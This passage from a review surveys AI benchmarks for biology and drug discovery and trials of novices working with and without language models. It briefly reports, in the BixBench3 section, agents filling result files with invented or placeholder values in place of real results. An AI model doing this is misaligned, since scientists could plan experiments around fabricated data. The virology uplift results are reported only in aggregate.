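Most of these tasks produce a single answer rather than the many connected results of a study. The original BixBench consisted of shorter analyses, and leading models at first scored about 17% when they had to answer in their own words. *Speak to a Protein* (2025) attributes these low scores partly to noise in the benchmark. On a verified set of 50 questions, the paper's agent scored 78.5% and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 65.3%.

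*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on entire computational studies. The team works at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI research agents. In each of 20 tasks, an agent receives a research objective, the methods to use and the raw data from a published study, which average 67 gigabytes per task. It has 24 hours to produce between 4 and 14 result files, such as a table of genes that became more active after a treatment. A program compares these files, 138 across all tasks, with the ones from the original study.

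The program scores several kinds of agreement and multiplies the scores. A table that scores 0.95 for including the right genes, 0.95 for the right samples and 0.88 for the right values gets 0.79 overall, just short of the pass mark of 0.80. To set this mark, Koch and colleagues had experts rate 25 files from one model. The files that kept the main biological meaning of the originals scored 0.80 on average. Unless those files all scored the same, some of them scored below 0.80, so the benchmark probably fails some useful work.

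None of the 13 models passed half of the files on average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, Kimi K3 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 46% each. Models did much worse on large datasets, with an average score of 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data, compared with 37% on tasks with less than 50.

Models also did worst on files that took the most steps to produce. Their pass rate was 30% for files made directly from the raw data, 44% for files one step further on, and 24% for later files. The higher rate at the second step suggests that errors do not simply accumulate, possibly because a list of the most affected genes can be right even when the counts behind it contain small errors.

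Koch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label what went wrong. Agents stopped before finishing about twice as often in the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts as they did overall, and in only one of the 65 attempts in the best quarter. In poor attempts, agents were also more likely to repeat a failing command or to produce files with invented or placeholder values in place of real results. An agent that quits wastes a scientist's time, but invented values are the most worrying failure because the scientist could plan the next experiment around a plausible made-up table.

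Other failures would do little harm in a laboratory. A colleague could correct the column names in a minute, but a program that looks for exact names treats the data as missing. Claude Opus 5 used the wrong column names or otherwise broke the format in three tasks and came seventh with 41%. With those tasks excluded for every model, it came second, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Automatic grading is also why Koch and colleagues prescribe the methods. An agent that chose a different valid method might produce a different table and fail. BixBench3 therefore measures how well an agent carries out a plan, but not how well it decides which analysis is worth doing. Any errors in the original studies become part of the answer key.

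### Resemblance and prediction

A test's resemblance to real work is a reason to expect its scores to predict usefulness. A model that can repeat the analyses in 20 studies probably has some of the skills needed for the next one. But that prediction needs checking, and the publications introducing LifeSciBench, GeneBench-Pro, BioMysteryBench and BixBench3 do not compare scores with time saved, experiments that worked or users' later judgements. OpenAI's announcement of BioBasicsBench has sections on results, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and remaining weaknesses, but none on laboratory outcomes.

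Experts rated the realism of LifeSciBench, reviewed the problems in GeneBench-Pro, attempted the questions in BioMysteryBench and judged 25 files from BixBench3. These checks of the tests themselves are useful evidence that the tasks are sound, but they cannot show whether a scientist using the higher-scoring model gets more done.

Some conclusions about usefulness go further than the benchmark scores show. Genentech and Roche built CompBioBench, a set of 100 computational biology tasks similar to Anthropic's, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% on it. Anthropic took this as further evidence that leading models are "genuinely useful collaborators for bioinformatics research." They may well be, but the score only counts correct answers. One of the expert reviewers OpenAI quotes likewise predicts that models that do well on GeneBench-Pro would clearly be able to help researchers, a prediction that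 a trial could test.

The same models can also compare quite differently on two realistic benchmarks. On LifeSciBench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar pass rates of 25.7% and 23.6%. On GeneBench-Pro, which OpenAI released two weeks later, they scored 12.0% and 3.1%. GLM 5.2 scored 4.6% on GeneBench-Pro, well below GPT-5.5, but finished about two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on BixBench3. Each benchmark may predict success at a different kind of work, but a laboratory choosing between these models cannot use the realism of the tasks to decide which result to rely on.

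Several of the benchmark makers also sell the models they test, so they have an interest in readers taking a high score as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI's own models came first on LifeSciBench and GeneBench-Pro, and the BioMysteryBench results that Anthropic discusses are for its own Claude models. This does not make the scores wrong. OpenAI used GPT models to make GeneBench-Pro harder, which it suspected would put those models at a disadvantage, and it gave 50 of the problems to Artificial Analysis for independent testing. Koch and colleagues tested models from other companies.

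OpenAI says the next step for LifeSciBench is studies in working laboratories, and warns that a strong score does not directly measure research impact. Such a study would need to include many more models than the five first tested on the benchmark.

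## Choosing and designing molecules

Medicinal chemists design and make compounds that might become drugs, and much of their job is deciding which compound to make next. A good compound must act on its target at a low concentration (potency), pass from the gut into the blood and then into the right cells (absorption), survive the liver's enzymes long enough to work (stability), and do little harm elsewhere in the body (toxicity). Chemists can measure these properties one at a time, but any change to the molecule may alter all of them.

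Suppose a chemist adds a greasy ring to a compound to fit a greasy pocket in the target. The compound will probably bind more tightly, and it may cross cell membranes more easily. But greasy compounds also tend to dissolve poorly, break down faster in the liver and block hERG, the heart channel that caused trouble in the programme Hughes and colleagues describe. A language model can recite these tendencies because they are in textbooks, but textbooks don't give the size of each effect for this ring on this compound. The chemist should probably keep the ring if potency rises tenfold and stability falls by a third, but not if potency rises by a third and stability falls tenfold.

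A test of chemical knowledge can therefore fail to measure the hard part of choosing and designing molecules. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) reports that leading models did well overall on ChemBench, a set of 2,788 chemistry questions, but were weak at judging preferences and at estimating how likely their answers were to be correct.

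### What MedChemBench asks

OpenAI announced MedChemBench on 20 November 2026 as a test of whether models can read structures, interpret results and choose compounds. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), says the 99 problems come from 117 recent papers and patents and involve 761 different structures. Each problem is set partway through a project. The model receives the target, the researchers' aim, the compounds already studied and some of the results, and the later results are the answer key. Of the 99 problems, 48 ask which molecule to take forward, and 26 ask how changing part of a molecule would alter its properties. The others cover absorption and metabolism (8), design (6), safety (4), synthesis (4) and assays (3).

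GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2% and GPT-6 Luna 35.0%. OpenAI divides the credit into four parts, apart from 0.3% for correct formatting. The scores for each part come from a paper dated 9 November, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are for GPT-6 Astra:

| Part | Average share of the credit | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure | 37.5% | 95.4% |
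| Scientific explanation | 35.8% | 91.1% |
| Ranking and selection | 17.5% | 50.4% |
| Numerical prediction | 8.9% | 47.0% |

Weighting these scores by their shares gives a total of about 82%, slightly below the reported one, probably because the shares differ from problem to problem. Structure and explanation contribute about 68 of those points. A model that matched GPT-6 Astra on those two parts but got every selection and numerical prediction wrong would still score about ten points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra earned about 49% of the points for selection and prediction. How good that is depends partly on how many candidates the model had to choose from, since random guessing would be right half the time with two candidates but only a tenth of the time with ten.

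The total score is also a poor guide to which model chooses best. The scores of the paper's 11 models, all from OpenAI, ranged only from 43.6% to 52.8% on ranking and selection and from 37.7% to 47.0% on prediction. Because these tasks carry so little of the credit, the differences can change the total by about 2.4 points, while the totals span 48 points. At least one other model chose better than GPT-6 Astra.

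GPT-6 Luna scored 12.4% on structure but must have scored at least 43.6% on ranking and selection. This gap is odd if choosing well depends on reading the molecules correctly. A model may often be able to rank compounds from the experimental results it receives, or guessing may account for much of the score.

The progress on structure is still valuable. In one problem, the model must attach two pieces to a central core while keeping an 18-atom ring intact. GPT-6 Astra built the molecule correctly in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten and produced a ring of 15 atoms. Any advice Sol gave next would have been about a different molecule.

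### Two compounds against PRMT5

One of the prediction problems concerns three related compounds that block PRMT5, a protein studied in cancer research. *Discovery of TNG908* (Cottrell, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) explains that such compounds can selectively kill cancer cells that have lost both copies of the MTAP gene, if the compounds exploit the chemical changes that the loss causes.

The model receives the structures and earlier results and has to predict how strongly each compound blocks PRMT5 in cells, how easily it crosses cell membranes and how fast liver enzymes break it down. In the later experiments, compound 23 blocked PRMT5 at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed membranes more easily and broke down more slowly.

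Knowing which of two compounds is better on each property isn't enough to tell which would make the better drug. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that compound 23 works at concentrations above 10 units, reaches 80 units in the blood and loses half its concentration every two hours. It falls to 10 units after three halvings, so it works for six hours. Compound 24 works only above 20 units, but it reaches 160 because the body absorbs it better, and its concentration halves every four hours. It also takes three halvings to fall to its minimum, but these take twelve hours, so the less potent compound works for twice as long.

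Suppose a model predicts that compound 24 needs 40 units and that its concentration halves every two hours. Each prediction is off by a factor of two and would get half credit under MedChemBench's rule for numerical answers. But together they imply that compound 24 works for only four hours, so the model would recommend compound 23. A model could therefore average 47% on predictions and still make many wrong choices.

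The best choice also depends on the disease. The compound Cottrell and colleagues describe can enter the brain, and a team treating brain tumours might accept much less potency in return.

### What OpenAI does not conclude

*OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the results "do not establish whether models can discover new drugs or improve laboratory decisions." The problems are based on finished research, and each response was a single attempt without tools, feedback or new experiments. OpenAI also could not rule out contamination from the published papers and patents. Memory can't have helped much with the predictions, because a model that remembered a paper's results should have earned more than half of the credit for them, but it could have helped more with the explanations.

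A model may also lose marks for a sound design that differs from the published one, so OpenAI wants to compare its grades with those of independent medicinal chemists. Most numerical answers come from measurements in a single study. Another laboratory might have measured somewhat different values, and a model that predicted those would lose credit.

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers the benchmark close to its ceiling and in need of a harder version. The total score is close to the ceiling, but the models still miss about half the credit on selection and prediction. Giving those parts more weight would make the benchmark harder without adding problems. It would do little to separate the current models, though, because they score so similarly on both parts.

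### Decisions from preclinical data

Agents with tools and raw data also have trouble choosing compounds. *TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the biological data company LatchBio, tested 11 models in June 2026 on 100 tasks from preclinical pharmacology. This field studies what a compound does before anyone tests it in people. In each task, the agent receives files from real assays and must draw a conclusion that a program can mark, such as which proteins a compound binds. Agents attempted each task three times.

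Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 59.3% of attempts (95% interval 51.1% to 67.6%), followed by GPT-5.5 at 55.3%. Opus 4.8 passed 41 tasks on all three attempts and failed 28 on all three.

The average pass rate was 70% on tasks about exposure, meaning how much of a compound reaches the body and for how long, but only 19% on tasks about which screening hits to follow up. Each figure comes from just four tasks, but larger groups of tasks show a similar gap. The average was 57% on 20 tasks that mostly asked for a calculated value, a yes or no, or a single item, and 24% on 23 tasks that required choosing a group from many plausible candidates.

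Some of this gap may come from how answers are marked. In one task, an agent had measurements of how strongly a compound bound various kinases, a family of enzymes, and the correct answer was the 8 strong binders. If only the exact list passes, an agent can fail because of one wrong kinase, even though a chemist would find its list useful. Models were much further off in this task, since they listed all 33 kinases with any binding and three quarters of those were wrong.

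Other failures were errors of judgement. No model passed a task about finding new cancer uses for existing drugs. They failed because they favoured drugs that killed many kinds of cell over drugs that killed particular ones, even though a drug that kills nearly every kind of cell is more likely to be a poison than a treatment.

Knowledge of the literature sometimes made models' answers worse. One model correctly calculated that the strongest link in a dataset was between a vanadium compound and the gene SLC26A2, but it discarded this result and reported a well-known link between a drug and a gene instead. Knowing that link would have earned the model a point on a quiz. Le and colleagues attributed about a tenth of the scientific errors they could classify to models relying on prior knowledge over the data. They had designed many tasks to catch this mistake, so it may be less common in ordinary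 projects.

### Molecules judged by a program

Designing a molecule gives a model far more freedom than choosing from a list. *SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) gave agents 502 design tasks involving 102 proteins. Most were lead optimisation tasks, in which the agent starts with a promising molecule and must improve some of its properties while keeping others the same. The new molecule must also stay similar to the original and bind the target protein.

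Agents could make up to 8 calls to Boltz-2, which predicts how a molecule fits into a protein and how tightly it binds, and up to 15 calls to ADMET-AI, which predicts properties related to absorption, metabolism and toxicity. Han and colleagues limited the calls to imitate the scarcity of real experiments. They used the same two programs to judge the final molecules.

GPT-5.4 had the best total, 40.2%, but its success varied enormously between tasks:

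| Task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.4's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a lead | 340 | 57.6% |
| Build a molecule around one or two fragments | 60 | 1.7% |
| Replace the core but keep the binding | 52 | 3.8% |
| Write a rule that separates active from inactive molecules | 25 | 12.0% |
| Locate three important binding points in a protein | 25 | 0.0% |

About 196 of its 202 successes came from lead optimisation. If each type of task had counted equally, its total would have been about 15%. As with MedChemBench, the total depends heavily on how much weight the designers gave the easier part.

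The agents often mentioned a good molecule but didn't submit it. Han and colleagues evaluated the molecules that each agent had mentioned but not tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 3.8% of the tasks that required a new core, but would have succeeded on 32.7% if it had always chosen its best candidate. On lead optimisation, its success rate would have risen from 53.5% to 64.1%. These are upper limits, because it mentioned about 51 molecules per task when looking for a new core, and no chemist or model would always pick the best one. But a chemist might get more from the agent's longer list than from its final answer, particularly with a good way to test the candidates.

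Repeated runs often produce the same molecules. On 20 difficult but solvable lead optimisation tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in an average of 8.4 out of ten runs per task but produced only 3.7 different successful molecules. A team that wanted ten alternatives would have to run it many more times or ask it for variety.

### Computed and measured properties

A molecule that succeeds on SMDD-Bench has good predicted properties, but nobody has made it or tested it in cells or animals. Han and colleagues call the prediction programs, Boltz-2 and ADMET-AI, imperfect, but they treat their predictions as correct within the benchmark.

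The difference matters most for the molecules with the best predictions. Suppose predicted and measured potency have a linear relationship, with a correlation of 0.6, among the molecules an agent might propose. If the agent submits a molecule with a predicted potency two standard deviations above average, its measured potency will on average be only 1.2 standard deviations above average (0.6 × 2). The rest of the apparent gain is prediction error. An agent that searches more extensively will find molecules with higher predicted potency, but some of that improvement will come from molecules whose potency the program overestimates.

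One type of task in SMDD-Bench does use measurements. The agent sees ten active and ten inactive molecules and writes a rule to separate them, which Han and colleagues test on other molecules that laboratories have already measured. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this type with 28%, against 12% for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 did better on lead optimisation. With 25 tasks, the difference is 7 successes to 3, which could easily be luck. The two types of task also require different skills, so comparing them cannot show whether switching from computed to measured properties changes the ranking. To find out, somebody would have to make and test a sample of the molecules each model submitted.

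An advantage of computed properties is that a program can judge a new molecule in minutes, whereas making and testing it might take weeks. Benchmark designers can therefore ask for molecules that are in no database, so memorised results help less. About three quarters of the molecules that GPT-5.4 submitted for lead optimisation were missing from all four databases that Han and colleagues searched. They suggest that an automated laboratory could eventually replace the two programs. Even then, success would not guarantee a useful project, because individual tasks may have little therapeutic interest, as SMDD-Bench's makers acknowledge on its leaderboard.

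### When data are scarce

Chennakesavalu, Shmilovich and colleagues at Genentech, a drug company, tested three families of language models on predicting properties, converting between ways of writing molecules, and designing new ones. Their April 2026 paper, *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design*, reports that newer models were increasingly good at chemical tasks but still had a lot of room for improvement, especially in experimental settings with little data. New projects often have only a few tested compounds, so there is little data to base predictions on when chemists most need help.

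Chennakesavalu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on their tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The smaller model started out much weaker than the leading ones but became competitive with them. This is encouraging for a company that wants to train its own model. It also means that two models with the same score may differ in how well they do on other tasks, because one has been trained on tasks of exactly this kind.

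Older methods are another alternative to language models. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) compared several kinds of model on 165,541 records covering 26 measured properties and activities, including solubility, hERG blocking, DNA damage and activity against tuberculosis. The older models were mostly collections of decision trees that check a molecule for particular fragments or physical properties. Guo and Ding also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write rules linking molecular structure to each property, which a program then applied to molecules.

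Of 156 comparisons, classical models won 74 (47.4%), the language models' rules won 3 (1.9%), and neural networks built specifically for molecules won the rest. This is strong evidence against replacing a good classical model with written rules. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote the rules without being given the test molecules. A model that is given each molecule might do better than its own rules.

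Chemists can also use a language-model agent that runs a specialised model as a tool, as the agents in SMDD-Bench did with ADMET-AI, and then weighs the predictions against the project's aims. MedChemBench allowed no tools, so its prediction scores may understate what an agent could do. According to Faisal, OpenAI has proposed a version of the benchmark for agents.

### Random splits and fairer ones

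To test a model that learns from data, researchers train it on some of the molecules and hold back the rest. How they split the data can matter as much as which model they use.

A model can score well on a randomly chosen test set without learning anything that applies to new families of compounds. For example, a dataset might contain ten families of ten compounds, where the members of each family share a core and differ in one small group. If researchers hold back 20 compounds at random, almost every one will have several relatives in the training data, and the model can do well by giving each test compound roughly the same value as its nearest relative. That may not help with an eleventh family, which could be the one the chemist wants to make next. Holding back two whole families would test whether the model can make predictions for families it hasn't seen.

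Guo and Ding split molecules into training and test sets in three ways: at random, by keeping molecules with the same core together, and by keeping whole clusters of similar molecules together. For one set of compounds, they measured how similar each test molecule was to its closest match in the training data, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. The average was 0.80 with the random split, 0.70 with the split by core, and 0.46 with the split by cluster.

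The models' scores fell too. For toxicity, Guo and Ding used a measure of how well a model puts toxic compounds ahead of safe ones, where 1 is perfect:

| Split | Best classical models | Language models' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.635 | 0.381 |
| By core | 0.563 | 0.387 |
| By cluster | 0.442 | 0.329 |

The classical models stayed ahead, but their lead over the rules shrank by more than half. The rules lost less accuracy because they rely on general warning signs, such as known reactive groups, that also apply to unfamiliar molecules. Someone who saw only the random split would overestimate both the classical models' accuracy and their lead.

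A random split can be a fair test for a team making small variations on compounds it has already tested, because the new compounds will have close relatives in its data. Results on the harder splits are more relevant to a team moving to a new family of compounds.

Researchers can also split the data by date, training the model on compounds tested before a certain day and evaluating its predictions for later ones. This resembles a real project, in which chemists use early results to choose the next compounds, so later compounds differ from earlier ones in ways that a random split would obscure. Assays may also change over time. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, describes a study by Khalil and colleagues of more than 5,000 assays, in which holding back entire assays reduced performance more than holding back molecules with particular cores. A model can therefore make poor predictions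 for molecules similar to those in its training data because a laboratory measured them in a way that the data didn't cover.

MedChemBench gives a model the earlier results from each project and tests whether it can predict later ones. For a language model, this split by date is fair only if the later results were published after its training ended. A drug company can make sure of this by using its own unpublished projects. It could give several models the records up to last January, ask each which compounds to make, and compare their choices with what the chemists measured during the rest of the year. The company would have measurements only for the compounds its chemists decided to make, so it could not evaluate a model's other choices until somebody made and tested those compounds.

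## Trials of people with and without a model

A benchmark measures how well a model answers questions that an expert has already written. In research, a scientist also has to write the question, judge the answer and act on it. To measure how much a model helps people, known as uplift, researchers can give one group a model and the internet and another group only the internet, then compare their results. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

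Researchers report uplift in several ways, and the choice of measure can make the same benefit look large or small. Suppose 5% of people complete a task with the internet alone and 18% complete it with a model. The difference is 13 percentage points, and the success rate is 3.6 times as high. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) rise from 0.053 to 0.22, so the odds ratio is about 4.2. On an easier task, where 55% succeed without a model and 69% with one, the difference is 14 points, but the success rate is only 1.25 times as high and the odds ratio is 1.8. Both examples are close to real results from trials of 2025 models.

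The participants in these trials are mostly novices, because many of the researchers worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous biology. A drug company would care more about whether models help trained chemists and biologists, who may ask better questions and notice more of the models' mistakes.

The earliest trials found little benefit from using a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which 100 people did written planning tasks. GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly at most, and the gain was not statistically significant. RAND, a policy research organisation, found no significant difference between plans that people wrote with and without a model. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

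### Written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger benefit in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), which tested the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants did tasks from eight benchmarks, all on a computer.

Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design tasks. Most did one task, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

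Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was about 5% for people without models and just over 17% for people with them, or about three and a half times as high. They report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The benefit varied between tasks:

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
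| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long design task in virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

In the first two tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and anyone who made a mistake earned no credit for the question. When Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, people with models still did better.

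The long design task is the only one of the four where models didn't help. Participants received the most relevant published paper at the start. Models may therefore add less when someone already has the right source, as scientists working in a familiar field often do. But only about 15 people attempted this task, and Zhang and colleagues accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version they gave to people.

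Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who used the internet but no models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of these, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts scored 22.2%. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The comparison favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Novices without models had the same 90 minutes and scored only 5.1% on the virology test, so extra time was not enough by itself, but experts might have made better use of it.

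The small number of participants is a more serious limitation. The same ten people answered all the questions on six of the eight benchmarks, so the results depend heavily on how those ten used the models. Having each person work under both conditions helps cancel out differences in ability, but ten people cannot represent everyone who might use a model.

### Models that did better alone

On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than people who could use several models. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the 25.3% average for people with models, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2% for people with models.

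The participants didn't know which model was best. About half expressed uncertainty over which to trust, and 83% tried to verify what the models told them. Checking can lower the score of someone who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, although it is normally good practice.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model answers 50 correctly and a novice working alone would answer 5 correctly. If the novice uses the model but rejects 40 of its answers at random, about 30 of the remaining 60 will be correct. The novice's own answers to the other 40 questions add about 2, for a total of about 32. With the same model, a user who rejected only wrong answers would keep all 50 correct ones and might add a few more.

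Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring makes sense for a novice who is almost always wrong, but less sense for a scientist about to spend a month on an experiment, since even the best model got half of the molecular biology questions wrong. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

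Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. People with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They used only 18 of the exam's questions, with one participant for each, so the gap amounts to little more than one question. They also stopped collecting data on this benchmark early because some participants had found the questions online.

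### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial used many of the same models and found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either models and the internet or the internet alone. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

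All participants received four hours of training in how to use language models before learning which group they were in. They then had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no protocols or teacher, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that completed each task:

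| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal.

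The evidence of a benefit was strongest for cell culture. People with models were 1.25 times as likely to succeed, and succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (*P* = 0.059), although it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The result calls for some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had made no difference to any of the tasks, and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still have been about one in five.

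Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished. They estimated that someone with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. A modest benefit is therefore most likely, but it is still quite possible that there is none.

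The difference between models' benefits on written tasks and in laboratory work is smaller than it appears from the two headline figures. The odds ratio of 4.16 for written tasks cannot be compared directly with the 1.42-fold success rate for laboratory work. If internet-only accuracy on the written tasks was 5%, the interval from Zhang and colleagues corresponds to accuracy about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, a range that slightly overlaps the interval for laboratory work. In percentage points, the gain in cell culture (14 points) was larger than the overall gain on the written tasks (about 12 points). The cell culture gain looks small as a ratio because more than half of the participants without a model succeeded. But the average gain across all five laboratory tasks was only about 5 points, so models seem to have helped less with laboratory work.

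### Getting further without finishing

In the main result, someone who completes most of a task but fails at the end counts the same as someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. Active Site counts the steps differently and reports that the model group led at 16 of 17.

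This evidence is weaker than it appears because the steps are not independent. A person who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so if a few more people in the model group started a task, that group could lead at every later step. A separate analysis by Hong and colleagues counts each participant once, by the furthest step they reached. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

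A new student may benefit from a model's help in getting started. The trial's participants first had to find out what the task involved and what they needed, which a model can explain quickly. In the cloning task, people with models requested their first materials sooner than people without models, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

### How much the trial could have missed

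Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and they chose the number of participants accordingly. Fewer than 7% of each group succeeded, so the trial was much less likely to detect a real effect than planned.

If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large benefit its designers expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

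Other people had also expected a large benefit. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

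The typical forecaster was wrong mainly about the model group. A 95% interval for that group's true success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was far too high. The interval for the internet group runs from about 3% to 15%, which includes the forecast of 12%.

Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although they may have been better at judging the relative benefit. Their medians imply that people with models would succeed 1.33 times as often as people without them, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues later estimated from the pooled data. There were only 17 virologists, so this could easily be a coincidence.

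After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their expectations. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before anyone had published a detailed analysis of what had gone wrong in the cloning task.

### Hands, questions or wrong answers

The student with the contaminated PCR could fail again because they asked the model a poor question, got a wrong answer or did the lab work clumsily. A better model would help most with wrong answers, might help with poor questions, and could do little about clumsy lab work.

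People who emphasise manual skill point to tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that models can contribute less if the hard part of biology is physical work that depends on feel, judgment and years of practice than if it is finding information. Some evidence from the trial fits this view. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show a movement that a model would usually describe in words.

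The results for individual tasks fit less well with the idea that missing hand skills were the main obstacle. If they were, models should have helped more with cloning, which includes a good deal of planning that people can do on a computer, than with cell culture. But cloning was the only task in which the model group did worse than the internet group. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, and the model group did better still, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard for novices because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Videos may have taught people much of the tacit knowledge they needed for cell culture, in which case that knowledge was important but easier to acquire than many had thought.

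Another possible explanation is that novices asked poor questions. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts are relevant, or what to ask when an answer doesn't work. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have revealed a problem they couldn't describe. The gap between people and models in the study by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that novices don't use models as well as they could, even when the question is already written for them.

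If so, practice or training should help, but the trial offers little sign of this. People who used the models more, measured by the number of words the models produced, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. That estimate is imprecise, and word count is a poor measure of how well someone questions a model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

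*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that previous experience changed how much participants benefited in cell culture. But nearly all of their participants had very little experience, so we can infer little from this result about how much a trained biologist would benefit.

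### What went wrong in the cloning task

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which presents evidence that the models' mistakes mattered more than the original results suggested. They examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one part of the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. This part requires no manual skill, and a model with the right information should be able to do it.

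In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models requested the correct materials, and 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. Because the 56 seemed ready for the hands-on step, the low success rate made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

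| Stage | People with models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

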